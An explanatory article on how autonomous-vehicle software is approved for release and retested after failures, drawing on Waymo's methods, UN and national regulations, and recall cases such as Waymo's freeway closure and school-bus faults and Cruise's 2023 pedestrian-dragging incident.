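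A sound case for this claim doesn't show that one in 1,000 is good enough. If a pedestrian steps out like this once in 500 hours of driving, the claim allows one collision in 500,000 hours, and someone has to compare that rate with the risk the company has agreed to accept.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has described its release process in several papers. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, from 2020, the company does not base a release decision on any single method. Staff review the results of all the methods, including hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulated deployments, and apply engineering judgement to each case. The company approves the release if it concludes that the cars can drive in the new conditions without unreasonable risk. A safety board of senior executives oversees the teams that do this work.

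*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, from 2023, sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's equipment, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from the driving, such as a misjudged gap, and operational ones from running the service, such as a car that blocks a fire engine. Waymo's acceptance criteria also separate results by:

- how badly the event could hurt someone;
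- whether Waymo's car started the conflict or responded to another road user;
- the driving skill involved;
- whether the system was fully working or had lost some functions;
- whether the criterion judges single events or totals.

Suppose a new version cuts the predicted number of minor collisions by 30% but turns into oncoming traffic in two of a million simulated runs. The new version would score better on a single total. With separate criteria for severe events and for conflicts that Waymo's car started, reviewers would notice those two runs.

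*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, from 2025, turns this approach into guidelines for reviewing a release candidate, which Waymo intended for other companies as well as itself. The criteria include cybersecurity, predicted collision risk, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and whether cars get stuck and obstruct others. A car can obstruct others without hitting anything, so a developer who looked only at collisions might make the car stop more often and count that as an improvement.

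Waymo's papers describe what the company considers when deciding whether to release software, but they don't include the thresholds outsiders would need to check a decision. The people who approve a release work for the company, which loses money if they refuse.

### Nine practitioners on when to stop testing

Few companies have published as much as Waymo. *In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews of about an hour each with nine people at nine companies in six countries, each company either unnamed or not Waymo, about how they plan tests and when they stop testing.

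The participants started from the function, its requirements and its operational design domain (ODD), and then asked which environment could produce the evidence they needed. None described a fixed sequence of tests. One worked backwards from the objective the team had to demonstrate, and two wanted to move suitable tests into simulation.

The companies' reasons for stopping testing varied more. One company compared the results with requirements its team had set before testing. Two used measures of performance and coverage, and two relied partly on experience when the stopping point was unclear. Two said that time and resources influenced how much they tested, and this is probably true of other companies too.

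Two participants also described a saturation criterion, where the team stops testing once it has enough driving data and the car still behaves as expected. One of them releases software in stages, each with a mileage target. This works for common faults, but meeting a mileage target provides as little evidence about other rare failures as it does about deaths.

The participants had practical methods for collecting more scenarios, making simulators more realistic and getting data out of test cars. But they reported no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough, justify the safety of learned software, or deal with failures that nobody can reproduce. One participant uses goal structuring notation, which diagrams the links between safety claims and evidence, but still found the top-level claim hard to settle. Settling it involves ethical, legal and organisational judgement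 that more test runs don't provide.

Researchers have proposed a process in which the evidence can lead to release, a smaller operational design domain (ODD), more tests or a redesign. This is sensible because a team that can only approve or reject a release will be under pressure to approve it. Nobody has yet tried the whole process on an industrial project.

Nine participants is a very small sample. Even if a quarter of all companies had solved the problem of acceptance criteria, a random sample of nine companies would have about a 7.5% chance of including none of them. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers found seven of the nine participants through their own contacts and none through calls on social media. Each company had one representative, who may not have known how its executives make the final decision, and the researchers didn't inspect any test records. No participant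 was based in the United States, where the largest driverless fleet operates. The later interviews raised few new themes, so the list of problems is probably fairly complete for companies like these, but it can't show how common each problem is.

### Applying for approval under the UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). Their technical content is largely the same, but their legal effect differs, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, and is a template that each country must turn into its own law. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some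 light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

An applicant has to take roughly the following steps. The details come mainly from *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley.

1. **Describe the system and its ODD.** The description includes the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic.
2. **Set up a safety management system.** This is the set of processes by which the company handles safety from development until after the sale. It needs periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.
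3. **Show that the test environments are credible.** This applies to tracks and roads as well as to simulators.
4. **Write the safety case.** It has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".
5. **Back it up with tests.** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and real traffic, and the authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
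6. **Prepare for monitoring.** The car needs a recorder whose data others can read in a standard format. The manufacturer must investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The authority checks some of this directly, but much of what it sees comes from the manufacturer:

| Subject | What the manufacturer supplies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Policies, processes and records | Audits them |
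| Scenarios | The analysis of what the car may meet | Audits whether it covers foreseeable conditions |
| Simulation | The tools, their validation and the results | Judges whether they suit the purpose; may ask for a demonstration |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | Reviews it, or has an assessor do so |
| Track and road tests | Its own results | May require additional tests |
| Use after release | Monitoring data and event reports | Evaluates the reports and can follow them up |

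An audit of safety management can be rather abstract. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires the authority to verify that the safety policy defines principles, recognises the risks, sets out who is responsible and contains evidence of commitment to safety. A company can meet all these requirements and still have a car that brakes too late, but the audit can reveal whether an engineer who finds a fault has any way of stopping a release.

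Even a definition can change what the applicant has to test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May a representative of Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question, noting that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists.

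Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can apply for approval in one country and sell in others. The choice of authority matters because a weak review affects all of them. UNECE's session records show that Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Countries that receive the approval therefore rely on the granting authority's engineers.

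Nobody can yet obtain an approval under Regulation 185, which takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Countries have six months to object, starting from the United Nations' notice on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June, before that period began, that the rules would enter into force in about a month. A country can accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it when it takes effect, so an applicant should check each market against the list of countries applying it.

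GTR 26 has no comparable starting date for manufacturers. The vote established it as a UN text, and each member of the 1998 agreement is then expected to begin its own legal process. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the text must explain why in writing. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

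### Who decides in the EU, the US, Britain and China

| Place | Who decides | On what evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Audit of safety management, assessment of the safety concept, track and road tests | In force, for three uses and mostly small numbers |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles; some states also require permits | Compliance with federal standards, none of which covers automated driving as such | New federal guidance in preparation |
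| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and that a suitable company will answer for it | Detailed rules in preparation |
| China | The industry ministry | A mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Standard going through approval in July |

The European Commission's regulation covers driverless vehicles in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This is easier to calculate than freedom from unreasonable risk in general, but any overall comparison can hide a higher risk to pedestrians. The manufacturer submits its acceptance criteria and a signed-off safety concept. The authority or its technical service, a test organisation working for it, then assesses the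 safety concept and the safety management. The regulation's contents list includes ten groups of test scenarios, seven for the track and three for the road.

Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. In March 2026, the European Commission began lifting this limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for these systems. The tests include placing the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, such as behind a bend and at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, defined in the rules as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the manufacturer chooses a dummy the size of a six-year-old, a car can pass all eight tests without any evidence that it would stop for a crawling toddler. An authority that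 notices this gap can demand extra scenarios.

In the United States, the federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale. The manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. A conventional car with a driverless system can meet all of these standards because they do not cover how well software drives. California and some other states partly address this omission by requiring permits.

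The UN approach is hard to copy in American law because federal standards have to be objective and specific, while the GTR requires a convincing argument. MEMA (2026), which represents American suppliers, supported the GTR but told NHTSA that the US would need a new federal standard to bring any of it into law. Sidley's lawyers think the US "almost certainly" won't do that, though they expect the text to influence regulators. NHTSA is instead replacing its 2017 guidance one chapter at a time, as announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Possible chapters include the safety case and safety management, according to an October document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Such guidance isn't binding. A bill before Congress, introduced in February 2026, would give NHTSA clearer powers over automated driving and replace many state rules.

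Britain's Act separates the question of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally from the question of which company is responsible when it does. Other systems tend to mix the two. The transport secretary authorises the vehicle only if a company of good repute and sufficient means takes on that responsibility. The safety principles, which use a careful and competent driver as their benchmark, guide the decision. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. This gives companies a stronger reason to be honest than any document format does. The transport research company TRL has proposed a six-step process for approving the rest of the vehicle, such as its doors and lights. It starts with the choice of approval scheme and ends with a decision by the Vehicle Certification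 Agency and further checks.

China's representative told the UN working group that the country's national rules build on the UN's draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. Huang (2026) reports in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that the standard is mandatory and was still going through approval in July. A manufacturer that plans to sell in both Europe and China can probably reuse much of its evidence, but should expect more fixed requirements in China.

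### Safety cases or fixed tests

One argument for safety cases is that fixed tests miss some failures. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system with the published safety case, passed a test in which it hit a pedestrian, because the test required only that it start braking. One set of tests also can't suit every kind of vehicle, and manufacturers tune their cars to published tests. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the tests are sufficient, and readers can challenge any part of that explanation, as the 60 track runs show.

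One objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer picks the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Suppose an unsafe car has a 20% chance of looking safe in any one analysis, and the team tries five independent analyses with different data, simulators or benchmarks. The chance that the car looks safe in at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A safety case that includes only a favourable analysis could mislead even if every statement in it is true.

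In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with an independent adviser involved. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same mistake.

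Defenders of safety cases can reply that manufacturers influence fixed tests too. The manufacturer chooses the smallest object in the EU's parking tests, and it can prepare for every published scenario. Defenders can also point out that the UN rules don't rely on the manufacturer's word, because an authority or assessor reviews the case. That second argument is good where the reviewer has the staff and the power to refuse, but poor for the United States, where no federal body has to review a safety case before a car goes on the road.

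The two approaches also work well together. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe "acceptable means of compliance", in which an authority publishes a method it will accept. A manufacturer may use another method if it can show that it is at least as good. A small set of fixed tests can then reject plainly unsafe cars, while the safety case covers everything those tests leave out. The EU already combines the two to some extent. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, adds that experience on the road will be the true test, though other road users will already be exposed to the risk by then.

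A review can only be as thorough as the questions reviewers ask. Reviewers should also choose some of the test scenarios themselves. An assessor with only a day could take one figure from the safety case, such as the 60 track runs without a failure, and ask for the record of every run the team made on that track, including any left out of that figure.

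## Failures after release and retesting each update

Some failures appear only after release, because real roads contain situations that no test included. The company then has to limit the danger before it understands the cause, and later show that its repair works and hasn't broken anything else. A sound procedure has eight steps:

1. Restrict operation, so that no car drives in conditions like those of the failure.
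2. Reconstruct the event from the car's records: what the sensors recorded, what perception reported and what the decision software chose.
3. Reproduce it in a test that the released software fails. If the software passes, the test lacks whatever caused the failure.
4. Vary the place, the light, the markings and the other traffic, to find out how far the weakness extends.
5. Fix the software until it passes the original test and the variants.
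6. Rerun the whole test suite, because a repair can cause failures elsewhere.
7. Restore service in steps, starting with few cars or easy conditions.
8. Watch for a recurrence, with a limit set in advance that brings back the restriction.

Step 6 is the easiest to skimp on, because by then the repaired software already passes the test that everybody was worried about.

### Waymo's freeway closures

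In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into parts of freeways that road crews had closed. Waymo described the spring events in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from a second filing, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

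| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
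| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install an update |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 29 June | The last of the driverless cars has the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
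| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that crews had closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo owns all these cars, so a recall involves a legal filing and a software update rather than a workshop visit. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers cars with the sixth. Some November reports repeated the June figure of 3,871.

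California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Besides the construction zones, the DMV cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas that had them. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists on board (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*).

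The sources give different dates for the last entries. A DMV spokesperson said three cars entered a closure on US 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the filing lists three entries on 9 November. Either one date is wrong or there were two such events. The date matters because only an entry after 6 November counts against the change Waymo made that day.

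### What the filings establish about the causes

According to the June filing, the cars failed to recognise the signs closing the ramps in April. In May they crossed a line of cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause empty.

That "and/or" covers two faults that need different repairs. Either perception missed the cones and needs improving, or it detected them and the decision software steered across the line anyway, perhaps to avoid a braking car, in which case the software's priorities need changing. An engineer can distinguish the two by simulating the last seconds before the entry and giving the decision software the true positions of the cones. If the simulated car stays out of the closed lane, perception was at fault. The seven cars may not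 all have had the same fault, so each needs its own reconstruction.

Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The update improved the car's recognition of construction zones and its response to emergency vehicles in them, raised the zones' priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and made its remote assistants better able to help. Making all these changes at once is reasonable when road workers are in danger, but it means nobody can tell from the cars' later driving record which changes worked.

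### What can only be inferred about the tests

Waymo's filing does not describe how the company tested the June update. The autumn entries therefore have several possible explanations:

- The tests covered closures like those of April and May, but not the ones that the cars met in autumn.
- The tests covered the right closures, but the simulated cones were easier to detect than real ones at night.
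- The June update worked, and a later release undid it.
- The repair worked on fifth-generation cars but not on the sixth generation, which has different sensors.

An investigator could narrow these down by reconstructing an October closure and running both the June and October software on it. If both fail, the June repair was too narrow. If only the October version fails, a later change broke the repair, and a regression test should have caught it. If both pass, the reconstruction is missing something, and the simulator may be at fault.

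The first explanation fits the spring failures well. After cars in Phoenix drove past signs into planned closures, Waymo improved how its cars detected closures. A month later, cars in another city entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between cones. The explanation fits the autumn failures less well, because on 9 November cars again drove into lanes marked with cones, which the June update was supposed to prevent.

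The summer shows how difficult step 8 is. No reported entry into a closure occurred between 25 June and 1 October, a gap of 98 days. In spring, entries occurred on three days in just over five weeks, although Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time. If the cars had still been entering closures on an average of one day every two weeks, the chance of 98 days without an entry would have been e⁻⁷, or less than one in 1,000. An analyst could have declared the problem solved, but eight entries followed in about five weeks.

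That calculation assumes a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for roadworks. The number of closures a fleet encounters depends on where crews are working, how they mark the lanes, and which freeways the cars use at night. A better measure is the number of different closures the cars have passed correctly.

Counting cars is also misleading. Five of the six April events happened on one day, and all seven May events happened on another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so seven entries may be one failure repeated seven times. Likewise, a hundred cars passing one closure correctly is weak evidence about the next closure. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails at fewer than 5% of closures, Waymo would need about 59 different closures with no entries, however many cars drove past each.

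When failures recur at one place, the operator can block that stretch of road for the whole fleet as soon as the first car goes wrong, to prevent more. Whether this would have stopped any of the seven cars in May depends on how much time passed between them, and the filing gives only the date.

### Building the closed-lane test

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, so a simulated test that checked only for collisions would have passed all of them. Where the speed limit is 65 mph, American guidance on roadworks allows gaps of up to 130 feet (40 metres) between cones along a closed lane, and a car can drive through such a gap without touching anything. The validator therefore has to use the lane's true position from the simulator to check that no part of the car enters it.

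The team can then vary the reconstruction:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Marking | Signs only; cones; barrels; a lorry with a flashing arrow |
| Way into the closed lane | From a ramp; straight ahead; from the next lane |
| Light | Day; dusk; night |
| Other hazard | None; a braking car; debris; a merging lorry |
| Closure on the car's map | Yes; no |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2, or 288 combinations. At one minute each, a single computer can simulate them all in less than five hours, so the team doesn't need to select a few. For track tests, the team might choose about 20, including several that passed in simulation.

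Whether a closure is on the map matters because crews sometimes close lanes without notice, such as after a crash. The 6 November change was reportedly meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that Waymo mainly tried to keep cars away from closures. If so, the change would not help with a closure that Waymo didn't know about. This is an inference from one phrase, but an assessor could test it by removing a closure from the map and running the scenario again.

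The suite also needs cases in which the lane is open. Crews often leave cones stacked on the shoulder, and a car that brakes hard from 65 mph for each stack would pass every closure test while endangering the traffic behind it. In other cases, a worker waves traffic into a lane that the cones appear to close, and a car that stays stopped blocks the road.

### School buses, floods and a person under the car

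A software update caused the failure behind Waymo's school-bus recall. American drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the failure began only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes treated the car as in the way and drove on.

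The tests probably lacked a scenario in which the car waits a long time at a school bus. The faulty release would pass a test that ends once the car has stopped. The test has to run until the stop arm folds back, with other vehicles waiting nearby, and the car should fail if it moves before then.

Waymo identified the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October it decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule, and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing refers to "successful validation" without details. It mentions no limit on driving near school buses before the correction, although the first known event was on 22 September.

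A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the correction. The period after the correction was much longer, so it could include most of the violations even if they had become less frequent. If violations fell from six a month to two, for example, two months before the correction would produce 12 and ten school months after it would produce 20. But the correction clearly did not stop cars from passing school buses. Waymo may have repaired the fault it found while other causes remained.

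The flood recall involved a failure of response rather than perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The developers apparently assumed that slowing down was enough. At 40 mph on a wet road, with half a second of delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 49 metres to stop, so it has to distinguish a puddle from a flood at that distance. Tests need to include both, since stopping for every puddle would also be dangerous.

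Waymo carried out step 1 the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing the final repair, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy. A restriction like this depends on knowing where the water is. A weather forecast would not show a burst water main on a dry day, so the restriction needs its own test.

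On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had not detected that she was under the car.

The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a collision. This makes sense after a scraped door, but not when the car has lost track of a pedestrian it has just hit. Simulated tests often miss this kind of failure because they end at the first contact, when the car has already failed the test. A test of post-crash behaviour should begin with the collision, place a person partly or wholly out of the sensors' view, and require the car to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and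 changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing misrepresentation of safety information among its reasons. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A regulator needs the full recording, including the seconds after the car has apparently stopped.

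Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The software may have stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, much as Uber's software in the Tempe crash discarded an object's earlier positions. A simple test is to drive a van between the car and the officer, blocking the car's view for two seconds. Waymo finished installing its correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

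### Deciding what to retest

An update to ordinary software starts with a change analysis. If an engineer alters the function that calculates following distance, a tool can list every module that uses it and every test that runs those modules. The team runs those tests first and can leave tests of unrelated functions, such as the door locks, until later.

The school-bus fault shows the limits of this method. Neither the feature that moved the car nor the stop arm had changed. A change analysis could have shown that the feature used predictions about other road users, but almost every driving decision uses them, so nearly the whole test suite would have been listed as affected.

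The analysis is even weaker for learned components. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, and comparing the old and new parameters reveals millions of small differences without showing which situations they affect. Small changes in a network's output can also affect how unmodified code behaves. Suppose a rule makes the car move on when the estimated probability that it is blocking a bus exceeds 0.6. If the old network estimates 0.55 in a particular scene and the new one estimates 0.65, the car will now drive off, even if the new network is more accurate on average.

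The safest answer is to rerun everything, and in simulation this is usually affordable. A suite of 200,000 one-minute scenarios takes a thousand computers less than three and a half hours. On ten hardware rigs that run in real time, the same suite would take two weeks, so the team has to choose. It should include:

- every earlier failure on the road, with its variants;
- tests of the most severe hazards;
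- tests that the old version passed by a small margin;
- a random sample of the rest, in case the change analysis is wrong;
- some new scenarios that the developers have not used for tuning.

Without the last group, developers may end up tuning the software to the suite, as manufacturers tune cars to published track tests.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The team should run both versions on the same scenarios and check the cases where the result changes, because an update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones, as in the earlier example of a retrained network. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 50, including 20 that the old one also failed. The update has then fixed 40 failures and introduced 30.

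These numbers are too small to show an overall improvement. If every changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen about 28% of the time. The team should also run the old version twice, because some results may change without any update. If 25 results differ between those two runs, many of the 70 changes could come from flaky tests.

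The 30 new failures matter more than the total. If 29 are slow merges and one is a car driving past a stopped school bus, the team should hold the release until someone has explained the school bus failure. The team should also compare the margins by which tests passed, since a shrinking margin can reveal a problem before a test fails.

After the simulated and track tests, the new version can run in vehicles without controlling them, as Tesla's networks do, while the old version or a human drives. This works fairly well for a lane closure, because the first decision is the dangerous one and engineers can see whether the new version would have steered between the cones. It works poorly for the wait at a school bus, because engineers need to know what would happen after the new version had already made the car behave differently.

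If two versions disagree once every 100 miles during silent running, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week produces 40,000 disagreements a week. Nobody can watch them all, so the team needs programs that pick out the serious ones, such as when one version plans a path into a closed lane. A fleet that has stopped using freeways also collects no freeway data, which is one reason for Waymo to keep testing there with specialists on board.

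### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged rollout, the company gives the update to a small part of the fleet, monitors those cars for a set time, and then extends the update to more of the fleet. This limits the harm from a bad release, but a small group of cars is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school-bus fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one every four days across roughly 3,000 cars. At that rate, if 5% of the cars had run the release for two weeks, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 15%.

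Most violations don't lead to a citation, so the company should search the cars' records for the violations themselves. A program can flag every time a car moves past a school bus's extended stop arm, even if no police officer or camera recorded it. If there are ten such events for each citation, the chance of seeing at least one in the same two weeks rises to about 81%.

Stages can also depend on driving conditions. After a freeway failure, a company could first allow daytime trips on stretches without planned roadworks, then night trips, and finally routes that pass closures, initially with a specialist on board. Waymo reported in its amended filing of 2 July that freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but did not specify which roads or times came first.

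The company needs to be able to revert to the previous software version at every stage of a rollout. Reverting is quick, and the school-bus fault had not appeared before the August release. But reverting also removes every other repair made since the previous version, so it can bring back old dangers. Before each rollout, the team should check that the old version still works with the current maps and hardware, and decide which events would require reverting to it.

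### UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in countries that apply it. The United States does not, so it did not govern Waymo's updates there. A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, and the certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to:

- identify the vehicles that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
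- assess whether it affects any approved function, or any other system needed for safe driving;
- document its purpose and confirm that it has passed verification and validation;
- protect it against tampering and tell the vehicle's user about it.

Software for an approved function can carry an identification number, called an RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car. If an update changes something the authority approved, the manufacturer must seek an extension or a new approval, and the number then changes.

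The regulation requires a car to return to its previous software version, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This protects drivers from a failed installation, but not from an update that installs correctly and makes the car drive worse. The regulation doesn't specify which tests an update needs or how many.

The manufacturer decides whether to involve the authority based on its own analysis of what changed, and that analysis is least reliable for learned components. An engineer could honestly describe the August 2025 release as a better prediction method that did not change the rules for school buses. If the manufacturer concluded from this that the update did not affect the approved functions, it could send the update to every car without asking the authority first.
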